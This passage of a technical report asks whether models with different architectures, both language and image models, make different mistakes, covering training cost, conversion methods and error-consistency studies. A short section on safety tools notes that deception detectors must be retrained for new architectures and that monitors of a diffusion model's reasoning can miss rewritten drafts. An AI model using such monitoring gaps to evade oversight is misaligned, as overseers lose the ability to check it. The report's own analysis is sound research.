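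This lets a model store more knowledge without a matching rise in computation, so it could change which rare facts the model gets wrong. The router may also send an unusual token to unsuitable experts. But the model still processes the same tokens in the same order, through the same attention layers, and learns to predict the same thing. The word "experts" can mislead a buyer, because all 128 train together on a single prediction and depend on the attention layers' output, so they are not independent advisers.

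### Ranking the options

The table ranks the options, from most to least, by how much each would probably change a model's mistakes compared with an ordinary transformer trained on the same data. The ranking is inferred from how the options work, not from measurements.

| Option | Changes the information available? | Changes the order of computation? | Changes the objective? | Mistakes most likely to change |
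|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion over the whole text, from scratch | Yes, it sees both sides | Yes | Yes | Hasty answers, reversed facts, puzzles like Sudoku |
| 2. Predicting representations | Partly, it can drop detail | No | Yes | Fine detail, anticipating events |
| 3. Purely recurrent or state-space model | Yes, its memory is fixed | Yes | No | Exact recall, mixing up similar items |
| 4. Bytes or learned chunks | Yes, it sees letters and digits | Partly | Partly, it predicts bytes | Spelling, numbers, typing errors |
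| 5. Hybrid | Partly | Partly | No | Long series of changes, if its layers can make swaps |
| 6. Block diffusion, converted from an ordinary model | Within a block | Within a block | Only late in training | Hasty answers, repeated words |
| 7. Looped layers | No | Yes, more rounds | No | Problems with many dependent steps |
| 8. Mixture of experts | No | Hardly | No | Rare facts, perhaps; the main change is efficiency |

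Representation prediction's second place is the least certain ranking in the table, because its best-known examples work with images and video. The order also depends on the task. For checking serial numbers, a byte-level model may be a better partner than anything ranked above it.

The top two options both change the training objective, so if either makes different mistakes from a transformer, the layers may not be the cause. A builder who only wants fewer joint failures can accept the benefit without knowing where it comes from. But anyone who wants to credit the architecture would first need to train the same layers on the ordinary objective and see whether the difference disappears.

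## What a second architecture costs

Among the alternatives to a transformer, a hybrid is the cheapest to train to a given quality, and a diffusion model that fills in a whole text at once is among the most expensive. A fair comparison of two architectures requires training both on the same data with the same amount of computation. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimates that a single training run with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens costs about $100,000, so few teams make such comparisons with large models.

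### Quality at equal compute

The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid allow a close comparison between a transformer and a hybrid at a fairly large scale. Merrill and colleagues trained the hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens with nearly the same settings as the transformer. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with 49% fewer tokens, and its loss on web text with 35% fewer. After the main stage of training, the hybrid was better at maths (27.0 against 23.3) and worse at code (17.1 against 19.6). It led in every area after the second stage, but that comparison is less controlled because the team had doubled the batch size and slightly changed the data.

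The same team trained smaller models on identical data, including purely recurrent ones. At about a billion weights, the Gated DeltaNet hybrid scored 0.669 bits per byte on a set of maths, code and general questions, where lower is better. Pure Gated DeltaNet scored 0.677, the transformer 0.682, a Mamba-2 hybrid 0.698 and pure Mamba-2 0.718. The choice of recurrent layer therefore mattered more than whether the model had any attention. The models differed somewhat in size, so the smallest gaps are hard to interpret.

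Some of the hybrid's gain may come from the short convolution that Gated DeltaNet layers usually include, which blends each token with the few before it. A standard transformer has nothing like it. When Allen-Zhu added such blending to a transformer with 8 billion weights and also changed its position signals, it reached the plain version's MMLU score with about 28% fewer tokens. A developer who only wants a better model could therefore get part of the benefit without changing architecture.

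At this scale too, a purely recurrent model can score well on standard tests and still have weak recall. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, trying two or three learning rates for each design. At the largest size, the plain transformer averaged 66.9 on 13 standard tests, Mamba-2 67.3 and an improved Gated DeltaNet 68.0. But the recurrent models were worse at recall. In one test, the models read five people's birth years scattered through unrelated Wikipedia text and then had to give the first person's. With 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, the largest transformers were right more than 97% of the time and the best recurrent model of that size 68%.

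The recurrent models' memory could easily hold five names and years. Allen-Zhu suspects that these models are slow to learn what to keep when the question comes last, so longer training or better data might help. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) found that, among models with a billion weights, those with attention beat the purely recurrent one on tokens that repeat something from earlier in the text. This related gap is easy to miss in an average over all tokens.

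Small experiments can miss such differences, so a trial that finds two designs equally good may have been too small to tell them apart. When Allen-Zhu had earlier trained carefully tuned models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, most of the differences between architectures were indistinguishable from noise.

### What diffusion costs to train

A step of diffusion training takes only slightly longer than a step of autoregressive training. In *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Vicentino (2026) trained one small model of each kind on 50 million tokens of children's stories, for 20,000 steps on the same type of chip. The diffusion model took 113.0 minutes, 4.7% longer than the autoregressive model's 107.9.

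But the diffusion model needed more steps. The ordinary model did best after 14,000 steps and then began to overfit, while the diffusion model was still improving at 20,000. By then, each had gone through the stories more than six times. That repetition favours diffusion, though Gao and colleagues found that dropout can give an ordinary model an even larger benefit when data is scarce. The diffusion model also had 31.6% more weights, and Vicentino trained each model only once.

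The diffusion model's stories were more varied but less fluent. Of 1,000 stories from the ordinary model, 99.8% began with "Once", and only 3.3% had a unique five-word opening, compared with 93.4% of the diffusion model's stories. The diffusion model made occasional grammatical errors, which Vicentino illustrates but does not count. Some of the variety may come from temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random when it is raised. The diffusion model started at 1.2, while the ordinary model ran at 0.8. Varied openings also don't show that a model would make different mistakes on factual questions.

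The best evidence on the compute needed to reach equal quality comes from Wang, He and colleagues (2026), *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*. The title refers to an earlier finding that a diffusion model needs 16 times as much training compute as an ordinary autoregressive model to predict text equally well. Wang, He and colleagues trained about 1,700 models and got a similar figure, 17.8, with the older scoring method, which assumes that the diffusion model fills in blanks in random order. Diffusion models never do this in use, and scoring the same models in the order they actually use reduced the figure to 12.8.

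Changing the design reduced the multiple further. It fell to 7.8 with blocks of 32 tokens and separate parts of the network for reading the finished text and filling in the blanks, and to 3.0 with blocks of four. Small blocks lower the multiple partly by bringing back most of the left-to-right order of an ordinary model, which also removes much of what made diffusion different. A builder who picks the version with the lowest multiple may be using three times the resources for a fairly similar model.

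However, a model with worse prediction loss can still do better on a task. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 1.7 billion weights, including one that starts from random tokens, as DiffusionGemma does. That model predicted text worse than the ordinary model but beat it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, after both had trained on examples.

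### Splitting the training budget

Suppose a developer has enough compute for one good model and splits it equally between two. Part of a model's loss is irreducible, because nobody can predict every next word. The rest falls as compute C grows, roughly in proportion to C⁻ᵃ. Halving the compute multiplies this reducible loss by 2ᵃ, an increase of 3.5% if a = 0.05 and 11% if a = 0.15.

A current estimate of a follows from the scaling study in the Olmo Hybrid paper. Merrill and colleagues fitted the formula

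L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and E the irreducible loss. In the version they use to compare architectures, α and β are both 0.22. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the best use of twice the compute is to multiply N and D by √2 each. Both fractions then shrink by a factor of 2^0.11, which means that a is about 0.11. Halving the budget therefore raises the reducible loss by about 8%.

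Wang, He and colleagues report an exponent of 0.062 for ordinary models, but they fitted the total loss, including the part that training cannot remove. By their formula, halving the budget raises the total loss by 4.4%. Their models were also much smaller, and smaller models have more loss left to remove.

Halving the number of training tokens seems to raise the loss only slightly in absolute terms. Olmo 3 7B ended its main training with a loss of 2.17. By the fitted formula, it would have ended at about 2.19 with half as many tokens. Olmo Hybrid reached 2.14 on slightly fewer tokens than Olmo 3. A half-budget hybrid could therefore come close to a full-budget transformer, though a diffusion model trained on half the budget would be much weaker.

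The developer could instead require the second model to predict text as well as the first does. The table gives the compute this would take, as a multiple of the compute for one transformer. The figure for the hybrid comes from the 7-billion-weight Olmo models, and the figures for diffusion come from much smaller models.

| Second model | Compute for the second model | Total for the pair |
|---|---|---|
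| Hybrid | 0.65 | 1.65 |
| Another transformer | 1 | 2 |
| Diffusion, blocks of 4 tokens | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Diffusion, blocks of 32 tokens | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| Diffusion, whole text | 12.8 | 13.8 |

Training both models on the same dataset saves the cost of collecting another, but any errors in the data will then affect both models.

### Speed and memory in use

Recurrent layers save the most memory on long texts. For 32,768 tokens in Olmo 3's configuration, Merrill and colleagues calculate that a standard attention layer needs 512 MiB, one that shares keys and values, as is common, needs 128 MiB, and one that attends only to the last 4,096 tokens needs 16 MiB. A Gated DeltaNet layer, which is recurrent, needs about 1 MiB. A hybrid model saves less overall because its remaining attention layers still store every token.

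This can save substantial money. The team projected that generating the answers for a large reinforcement learning run, with texts of 32,000 tokens, would take 73,800 GPU-hours with Olmo 3 and 44,200 with Olmo Hybrid. Many newer transformers share keys and values between attention heads, but Olmo 3 7B doesn't, so the saving over those models would probably be smaller.

Diffusion models need far more computation to run than ordinary models if they reprocess the whole text in every pass. Bertolani and colleagues found that LLaDA used about 1,300 times as much computation as the ordinary Qwen3-8B to answer maths problems. Fast-dLLM, which works in blocks and can reuse its work on finished ones, used only 1.7 times as much. More computation does not always mean a longer wait. DiffusionGemma can be faster than an ordinary model despite its repeated passes, because a chip can process many positions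 at once.

### Engineering and safety tools

A team with two architectures needs two sets of kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a chip. It also has to repeat its evaluations, and it needs two training recipes because one that suits the first architecture may not suit the second. According to *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025), the best size for a diffusion model grows faster with the compute budget than the best size for an ordinary one. A team that uses its usual ratio of weights to tokens could therefore end up with a diffusion model that is too small.

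Olmo Hybrid had problems in post-training. Merrill and colleagues used much the same recipe as for Olmo 3, with the same data in the last two stages. The resulting assistant scored higher than Olmo 3 on MMLU (73.6 against 69.1) but lower on the 2025 problems of the maths competition AIME (10.2 against 20.4). They expect data adapted to the hybrid to help. Until someone tries this, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the architecture and how much from using a recipe tuned for another model.

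Olmo Hybrid's scores dropped sharply in vLLM, the software used to run it, unless the team switched off two standard optimizations. The team suspects that one of them introduces tiny rounding differences, which build up because a recurrent layer keeps updating the same state. Storing the state with more digits brought the scores back to a similar level. Switching off the optimization also works but slows the model down. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo Hybrid's speed fell from 3,077 tokens per second on each machine to 1,565, below Olmo 3's 2,164.

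Testers can easily mistake a fault like this for a weakness of the architecture. The fault would also make two models look more diverse than they are, since the hybrid would fail on questions it could answer with the right settings. Testers should therefore check that each model reproduces its developer's published scores before they compare errors. Separate kernels do have one advantage, since a bug in one set need not affect both models.

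A second architecture also needs its own safety tools, which are probably the easiest expense to overlook. Researchers study transformers partly by checking which earlier tokens each attention layer draws on. A recurrent layer leaves no such record because it merges those tokens into its state. Another common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. Researchers normally train each autoencoder on one layer of one model, so a second model needs its own set, and they have to interpret the features again. A detector that recognises deception from a transformer's internal activity usually has to be retrained to work on a different network.

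Monitoring a diffusion model's reasoning also requires deciding when to read it. An ordinary model only adds to its text, but DiffusionGemma can rewrite its draft within a block. A monitor therefore has to read either every pass or only the finished version, which may omit something that appeared earlier.

Developers also need to repeat their safety tests on the second architecture. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how switching to a hybrid affects safety. If a developer has only enough staff to examine one model properly, adding a second that nobody understands could increase the risk, particularly where a single failure is enough to do harm.

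### The hardware lottery

The transformer may lead partly because it suits the chips it runs on. Sara Hooker's 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. One of her examples is deep neural networks, whose main algorithms existed by the 1980s but became practical on a large scale only when researchers started using graphics chips made for video games. Chipmakers and programmers then optimize for the winning idea, which makes other ideas more expensive to try.

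Some alternatives to the transformer now outperform it on the same chips, especially with long texts. On a test of finding and combining information, Olmo 3 scored 95.8 at 4,000 tokens and Olmo Hybrid scored 92.2. They were about equal at 8,000 tokens, and the hybrid led by 88.4 to 83.2 at 16,000. Diffusion models can also benefit from current hardware. When a chip writes one token at a time for a few users, its arithmetic units sit idle much of the time, waiting for data from memory. Wang, He and colleagues point out that filling in a block of tokens at once uses those idle units.

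This weakens Hooker's argument as an explanation of why transformers remain dominant, but doesn't refute it. The alternatives that succeeded run well on graphics chips, such as recurrent layers that can train on many steps of a text at once. Older recurrent networks were good at tracking changes, but they fell out of use largely because they had to train on a text one step at a time. The hardware may thus exclude some of the designs that would differ most from a transformer.

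### Converting an existing model

A developer can avoid most of the training cost by converting a finished transformer. The conversion to a recurrent model relies on a similarity between the two kinds of layer. If an attention layer skips the softmax and uses its raw scores as weights, its output is

Σ (q · kᵢ)vᵢ = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q.

The sum in brackets on the right no longer depends on the query, so the layer can add to it token by token and discard the separate entries. It has become the state of a simple recurrent layer. The developer can therefore reuse the trained matrices for queries, keys and values. A typical conversion has four steps:

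1. Copy the transformer's weights, including all its feed-forward layers.
2. Replace the attention layers with recurrent ones that start from the old query, key and value matrices. To get a hybrid, leave some attention layers in place.
3. Give each new layer the same input as the layer it replaces, and train it to produce the same output.
4. Train the whole network to match the original's probabilities for the next token, a method called distillation.

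Bick, Li and colleagues (2024) used a version of this method in *Transformers to SSMs* to turn Microsoft's Phi-1.5 into a Mamba-type model. The conversion took 3 billion tokens, while the original had trained on 150 billion.

Conversion to a diffusion model is simpler, because the layers can stay as they are. Peng, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Retrain—Align*, started with Qwen3 models. They copied the weights, let every position attend to later positions as well as earlier ones, and trained the copy to fill in random blanks. Meanwhile, the unchanged original read the same text without blanks. The training loss was

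L = L_blanks + λ × (1 − cos(h_new, h_old)),

where L_blanks measures how badly the copy fills in the blanks, and h_new and h_old are the internal activity of the two models. The cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction, and the loss averages the second term over all layers and positions. The copy thus pays a penalty whenever its activity drifts away from the original's. The best setting for λ was 10.

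With the penalty, training was up to four times as fast. After 200,000 steps, a model with 1.7 billion weights trained with the penalty solved 40.5% of the programming problems in the HumanEval test within ten attempts, compared with 31.1% without it. Training on a sample of 0.8 billion tokens, repeated many times, worked better than training on the full 50 billion. Both runs took the same number of steps, so using the smaller sample reduced the amount of data needed but not the computation.

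The results were less impressive when the model had only one attempt at each problem. The largest converted model, with 4 billion weights, solved 30.5% of the problems, while Dream, a larger diffusion model that also started from a Qwen transformer, solved 56.7%. Dream's conversion took more training, on 580 billion tokens. That is still about a quarter of the 2.3 trillion used to train LLaDA from scratch, and Dream did better than LLaDA on most of the tests by Bertolani and colleagues.

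These savings come from keeping what the original learned, which may include its concepts and mistakes. The converted model starts with the same weights, and developers sometimes freeze large parts of them. Peng and colleagues found they could freeze the feed-forward layers and the lists of numbers that represent tokens without hurting performance. Their penalty also directly discourages differences between how the new model and the original represent a text.

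Distillation can pass on errors too. Suppose the original model gives "Sydney" a 70% probability of being the capital of Australia. A copy that has learned the correct answer from other text will score worse than one that repeats the mistake, because the score measures how closely a copy matches the original's answers.

A converted model can still behave differently where the new mechanism matters, as Dream does with Sudoku. Conversion may be enough for a builder worried about hasty answers or the computation that long texts require. If the builder worries instead that the transformer has learned something false, a second model trained from scratch on different data is a safer choice, even if it is another transformer.

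## Whether different image models make different mistakes

Researchers have compared architectures most cleanly in image classification, because many designs have been trained on the same 1.3 million labelled photographs from ImageNet. Most of this work dates from 2020 to 2023. The first studies found that models of different designs made surprisingly similar mistakes, and later ones showed that much of this similarity was due to the choice of test pictures.

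### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image and uses the same weights at every position. For example, the filter (−1, 0, 1) subtracts the pixel on the left from the pixel on the right. On a row of pixels with brightness 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9, it gives 0, 9, 9, 0, where the 9s mark the edge. If the edge moves, the 9s move with it. Each layer combines only neighbouring positions, so the network builds up from small details to whole objects. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and treats them like the tokens of a text. From the first layer on, every patch can draw on every other patch. Filipiuk and Singh explain in *Exploring Diversity in Neural Architectures for Safety* that attention treats the patches as an unordered set, so the network needs extra information about where each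 patch was. It also has to learn from data that neighbouring patches tend to belong together.

Convolutional networks might therefore rely more on local texture, and transformers more on overall shape. Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues tested this in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021), using pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The transformers classified the pictures by shape more often than the convolutional network did. But further training on blurred, recoloured and otherwise altered photographs made both kinds of model rely more on shape, so training as well as architecture can affect how much a model relies on shape.

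### Networks that agreed more than people did

In the 2020 study that introduced error consistency, Geirhos and colleagues had people and 16 convolutional networks sort pictures into 16 categories, such as dog and chair. One test used line drawings, another used silhouettes, and a third used pictures with the wrong texture. In all three, the networks' errors were more consistent with one another than people's were.

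DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have 121 and 18 layers and connect them differently, had the highest score, 0.79. Pairs of networks from the same family scored higher on average, but pairs from different families also scored high. On the pictures with the wrong texture, a standard ResNet-50 scored 0.71 with CORnet-S, a recurrent network designed to resemble the visual system of primates. Pairs of people scored 0.33 on average, and a person paired with either network scored about 0.07.

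These results do not show that architecture is unimportant, because all the networks used convolutions and were trained on the same photographs, while people have each seen different things. A fairer test would vary the architecture and the training data separately.

### Changing the architecture or the data

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 52 models, including vision transformers, on 17 sets of altered pictures. On sketches, most models made similar errors whatever their architecture or training objective. Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the models had learned the same shortcuts. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, for example, any flexible enough network can learn to treat a green background as a sign of a cow.

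This explanation makes two predictions. Training the same architecture on very different data should reduce agreement more than changing the architecture does. An architecture too restricted to use the usual shortcuts should also agree less with the others. The team tested both by comparing a standard ResNet-50 with four other models:

- VGG-16, another convolutional network
- a small vision transformer
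- a ResNet-50 trained on pictures in which the textures of paintings replace the original ones
- BagNet-9, which judges an image from tiny patches and ignores how they fit together

The table gives their error consistency with the standard ResNet-50.

| Other model | Sketches | Painted textures | Line drawings | Silhouettes | Wrong texture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
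| Vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| ResNet-50, different data | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| BagNet-9 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

Changing the data reduced agreement more than switching to VGG-16 or the transformer did. However, replacing every texture is a drastic change, and two ordinary photo collections would probably differ less. The retrained ResNet-50 was also trained on pictures like those in the second column, so it was probably much more accurate there, and unequal accuracy lowers the score. The line-drawing and silhouette tests used only 160 pictures each. Going by the error ranges that Klein and colleagues calculated, a score from so few pictures is uncertain by about 0.15 either way. The gap between 0.71 and 0.67 on silhouettes could therefore be chance, but the gap between 0.68 and 0.10 on line drawings is too large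 for that.

BagNet-9 shows that an architecture can reduce agreement between networks as much as new data can, if it stops the network from using the information other networks use. But BagNet-9 is also a weaker classifier, which lowers its scores in the table and makes it less useful as a backup.

In the same study, three models called SimCLR, which learn without labels from altered photographs, coped unusually well with noise and low contrast. Geirhos and colleagues found that ordinary networks trained on photographs altered in the same ways coped just as well. Without that comparison, researchers could easily have mistaken SimCLR's training objective for the cause. CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, made errors more like people's than most models did. This seemed to result from its architecture and training objective in combination, since neither explained it alone.

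### Which changes make errors diverge

In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) studied 82 models, comparing a standard ResNet-50 with models built or trained differently. They counted the images that only one model of each pair got right. Most comparisons used models with an accuracy of 74–78%, so that differences in accuracy would not distort the result. Retraining from new random weights changed the errors least. The effect was larger for changes to settings such as the learning rate, larger again for the architecture and then the training objective, and largest for the dataset.

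Models also worked better together when their errors were more varied. The ResNet-50 was right on 76.5% of the images, and ALIGN, which had learned from captioned pictures instead of ImageNet's labels, was right on 75.5%. Together they reached 83.4%. When only one of two very different models was right, it tended to be the more confident one, so a system that considered confidence could often pick the right answer. CLIP did better on man-made things and the ResNet-50 on nature. Models that differed only in architecture showed no such division by subject.

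Adding weaker models to a stronger one can improve accuracy if they are different enough. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues started with a model that was 82.9% accurate and reached 86.7% by adding only models that were less than 77.5% accurate. The first addition raised accuracy only to 83.2%, so most of the gain came from adding several more.

The finding that changing the architecture matters more than retraining from a new random start is fairly secure, because the models in that comparison were all trained on ImageNet. It is less certain which changes have the largest effects. Only two models represented a change of objective, and the models with the most unusual errors tended to differ in both objective and dataset. The gain from adding ALIGN therefore cannot be credited to the objective or the dataset alone, and certainly not to architecture.

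### Trivial and impossible photographs

All these scores depend on which pictures the test includes. In *Trivial or Impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) trained many versions of a ResNet-18, usually changing one thing at a time, such as the starting weights, the order of the photographs or the architecture. Error consistency stayed around 0.7 whatever they changed. Switching to DenseNet-121 affected it about as little as allowing small random variations in the graphics chip's calculations.

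They then tested 13 of these networks on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. All 13 were right on 48.2% of the photographs and all were wrong on 14.3%. If the photographs were equally hard and the errors independent, all 13 would be right on only about 0.8%, and all would be wrong on about one photograph in four million.

These two groups of photographs account for most of the score of 0.7. If two networks with the average accuracy of 69% made independent errors on the other 37.5% of the photographs, they would still score about 0.57 on the full set, because they always match on these two groups.

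Meding and colleagues repeated the test with 11 models chosen to be as different as possible, including a vision transformer, a recurrent network and CLIP. They called a photograph trivial if no more than one model got it wrong, and impossible if no more than one got it right. Of the photographs, 46.0% were trivial, 11.5% impossible and 42.5% in between. When they kept only the in-between photographs, error consistency fell sharply, and for many pairs of models it approached zero.

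This changes how to read the 2020 and 2021 results, because two networks can have high error consistency on a whole test and still fail almost independently on the photographs where a second opinion could help. Before rejecting a pair of models for high overall error consistency, a builder should check how many of the photographs were trivial or impossible.

The drop in agreement may have other causes. Deleting the photographs on which all models agree removes cases of agreement but no disagreements. With only two models, only disagreements would remain. Meding and colleagues reply that two models could still agree on the remaining photographs, which is true when there are many models. But a cleaner test would use one group of models to choose the photographs and another to measure agreement.

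Some of the disagreement may also be due to chance. From one pass through the training data to the next, a single ResNet-18 switched between right and wrong on an average of 12% of the photographs. In the controlled experiment, retraining the same architecture from scratch changed the errors about as much as switching to a new one did. A second training run of the same design might therefore provide much of the same variety without anyone having to develop another design.

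### Failures that a second architecture does not fix

None of this helps with photographs that nearly every model gets wrong, such as the 14.3% that all 13 networks misclassified. Even with the 11 very different models, 11.5% of the photographs were misclassified by at least ten of them.

In a test by Meding and colleagues, people shown one trivial and one impossible photograph picked the easier one 81% of the time. The impossible photographs often contain several objects or show something from an odd angle. The models averaged 64% accuracy on photographs with a clear main subject and 37% on those without one. A builder could use such signs to send difficult images to a person instead of relying on another network to recognise them.

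Wrong labels explained only a small part of the impossible photographs in this study, which relied on an earlier list of label errors. But in Guo's 2026 test, described earlier, they explained most of the cases where relabelling was conclusive. All 66 classifiers in that test disagreed with the label on only 3.8% of the same 50,000 photographs. Better models can probably recognise many of the photographs that once seemed impossible, so wrong labels make up a larger share of those that remain. If so, many of the shared failures of 2021 happened because none of the models was good enough, and better training did more to fix them than mixing architectures could.

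### Turning different mistakes into better answers

Rosales and colleagues compared a set of three networks with different architectures to sets of three ResNet-50s that they had trained to differ from one another. The networks in the mixed set generally differed more in their predictions and in which pixels influenced those predictions. The researchers report that mixing architectures also made internal activity more varied, although the layers in one of the ResNet-50 sets were even less similar.

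Yet despite this variety, most of the 364 trios that Rosales and colleagues tested did worse in a majority vote than their best member did alone. The trios combined models of very different quality, so two weak models could outvote a strong one. Suppose the best model gives a picture a 95% chance of showing a taxi, while each of the others gives "ambulance" 40% and "taxi" 30%. The vote goes to "ambulance", but averaging the probabilities gives "taxi" 52% and "ambulance" at most 28%. Averaging the models' scores also worked better than voting in the experiment, but many trios still did worse than their best member. The researchers also tried trios of ResNet-50 variants that differed only in width and depth. Combining these improved accuracy by less than 0.04%, so small changes to a design are not enough to make combining models worthwhile.

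Mixing architectures works better when the models are similarly accurate. In 2022, Filipiuk and Singh averaged the outputs of pairs of models that had all trained on the same larger version of ImageNet. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the pair's top ten. A medium-sized convolutional network did better when paired with a vision transformer than with a larger convolutional network, even though the larger network was more accurate than the transformer alone. Differences in training data cannot explain this result, but differences in training recipes might. The transformers also handled heavy blur better, while the convolutional networks handled altered contrast better.

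Images altered to fool a convolutional network tend to be much less effective against a vision transformer, and vice versa, according to research that Filipiuk and Singh summarise. Some of the effect can still carry over, so a second architecture is only a partial defence.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Klein and colleagues reanalysed the data from the 2021 study with 52 models and still found that people's errors differed from models' errors. *LAION-C* (2025), a newer test designed for models trained on huge web collections, found error consistencies between people and models of only 0.15 to 0.45. A person may therefore still be a better check on an image model than a second model is, if the person is accurate enough at the task.

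*Ten Architectures, One Error* (Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent comparison of architectures, though it comes from a specialised field. It compares ten kinds of model trained to identify land cover in an aerial image of farmland that records 204 wavelengths of light for each pixel. The models included a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees), convolutional networks, a transformer and a state-space model. All ten used the same training and test areas of the image, and each was tuned over 90 trials of different settings.

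The ten models' scores differed substantially, but all ten misclassified the same 1,156 of the 39,191 test pixels in all five training runs. In one run, 83% of the wrong answers on the pixels that every model missed came from mistaking one particular class for another. Faghih and colleagues attribute this to the light from the two classes looking too similar.

The researchers had to limit every model to a window of at most 5 × 5 pixels to keep training and test areas apart. Three of the designs normally use much larger windows, so this limit removed some of what makes them different. But if the two classes look the same at the recorded wavelengths, an eleventh architecture would not help much. A second image taken at another time of year, or with a different sensor, might help more.

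## Whether different language models make different mistakes

Researchers can rarely isolate the effect of architecture in language models as they did in image models, because most language models differ in other ways too. There is good evidence that models from different developers share many mistakes, but much less evidence on how far changing the architecture would reduce that overlap.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

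Kim and colleagues collected answers from two public leaderboards. The first, run by Hugging Face, had 349 open models and 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. The second, Stanford's HELM, had 71 models, many of them commercial, and 14,042 questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Wrong answers picked at random would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

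Some pairs of models almost always gave the same answer when both were wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 did so on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two.

The same study simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for similar jobs. If the employers ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, but they clearly did not get 20 independent chances.

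Models can also share misconceptions in specialised fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of the questions the vote was wrong even though at least one model had answered correctly.

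Multiple-choice tests limit how many ways a model can be wrong. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues gave 500 everyday calculations to models from five developers. The models solved between 45% and 63% of them. The correlations between their results were about 0.40 to 0.65, so the models often failed on the same tasks, but they made different kinds of error. One task asked for the balance after 18 months on a $50,000 deposit at 5% interest, compounded weekly. The reference answer was $53,892.27. ChatGPT gave $53,908.65, Claude $53,906.50 and DeepSeek $53,890.45. The grading was strict, and all three answers were marked wrong even though DeepSeek's was less than two dollars off. Comparing the answers would still have revealed a problem.

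### Why forecasting errors look so similar

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, which counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. The average correlation hardly changed when Spiro left out questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect one forecaster with some noise.

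These figures are less striking than they look, because each model's error is the difference between its forecast and the same outcome. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters choose their probabilities independently and at random. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25. If each forecaster's probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.2, their variance is 0.04. The correlation between the two forecasters' errors is then 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86, even though their forecasts are unrelated.

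Spiro points out that human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3, but this range comes from earlier research on different questions. The more informative result is that all three models were biased in the same direction, overestimating the probability that an event would happen by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points.

### What "same architecture" meant on the leaderboard

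Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much different factors affect the rate at which two models agree when both are wrong. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Factor | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Average for unrelated models of average accuracy | 39.8 | 60.2 |
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same "architecture" | +7.6 | Not included |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 | +13.6 |

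The third row is weak evidence that architectural diversity reduces shared mistakes, because "architecture" in the study's appendix is the name of the software class that loads the model, such as LlamaForCausalLM or Qwen2ForCausalLM. Nearly all of these classes are transformers. The list of 349 models contains only one state-space model, Falcon3-Mamba-7B-Instruct, so most pairs with "different architectures" are two transformers with different labels.

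The labels partly capture lineage rather than architecture. Most of the models labelled Qwen2 started from Alibaba's weights, but many carry the name of a hobbyist or small company that trained them further. The regression treats such a model and Alibaba's original as coming from different companies and having the same architecture, even though they share most of what they learned. The Llama label is looser and includes Falcon3, Yi and DeepSeek models from other developers, and even a Qwen2.5 model converted to the Llama format. The 7.6 points are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a builder replaced a transformer with a different design.

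The regression includes one design feature, whether a model is a mixture of experts. This changed agreement by at most half a percentage point, which was not statistically significant. HELM also included three Jamba models, which are hybrids, but the HELM regression had no architecture variable. Kim and colleagues published their data, so other researchers could check whether Jamba's mistakes were unusual.

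### Better models make more similar mistakes

On HELM, two models' accuracy had a larger effect on how often their errors matched than whether they came from the same company. The regression estimates that two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions both get wrong. If each model were one standard deviation more accurate, the figure would be 74%.

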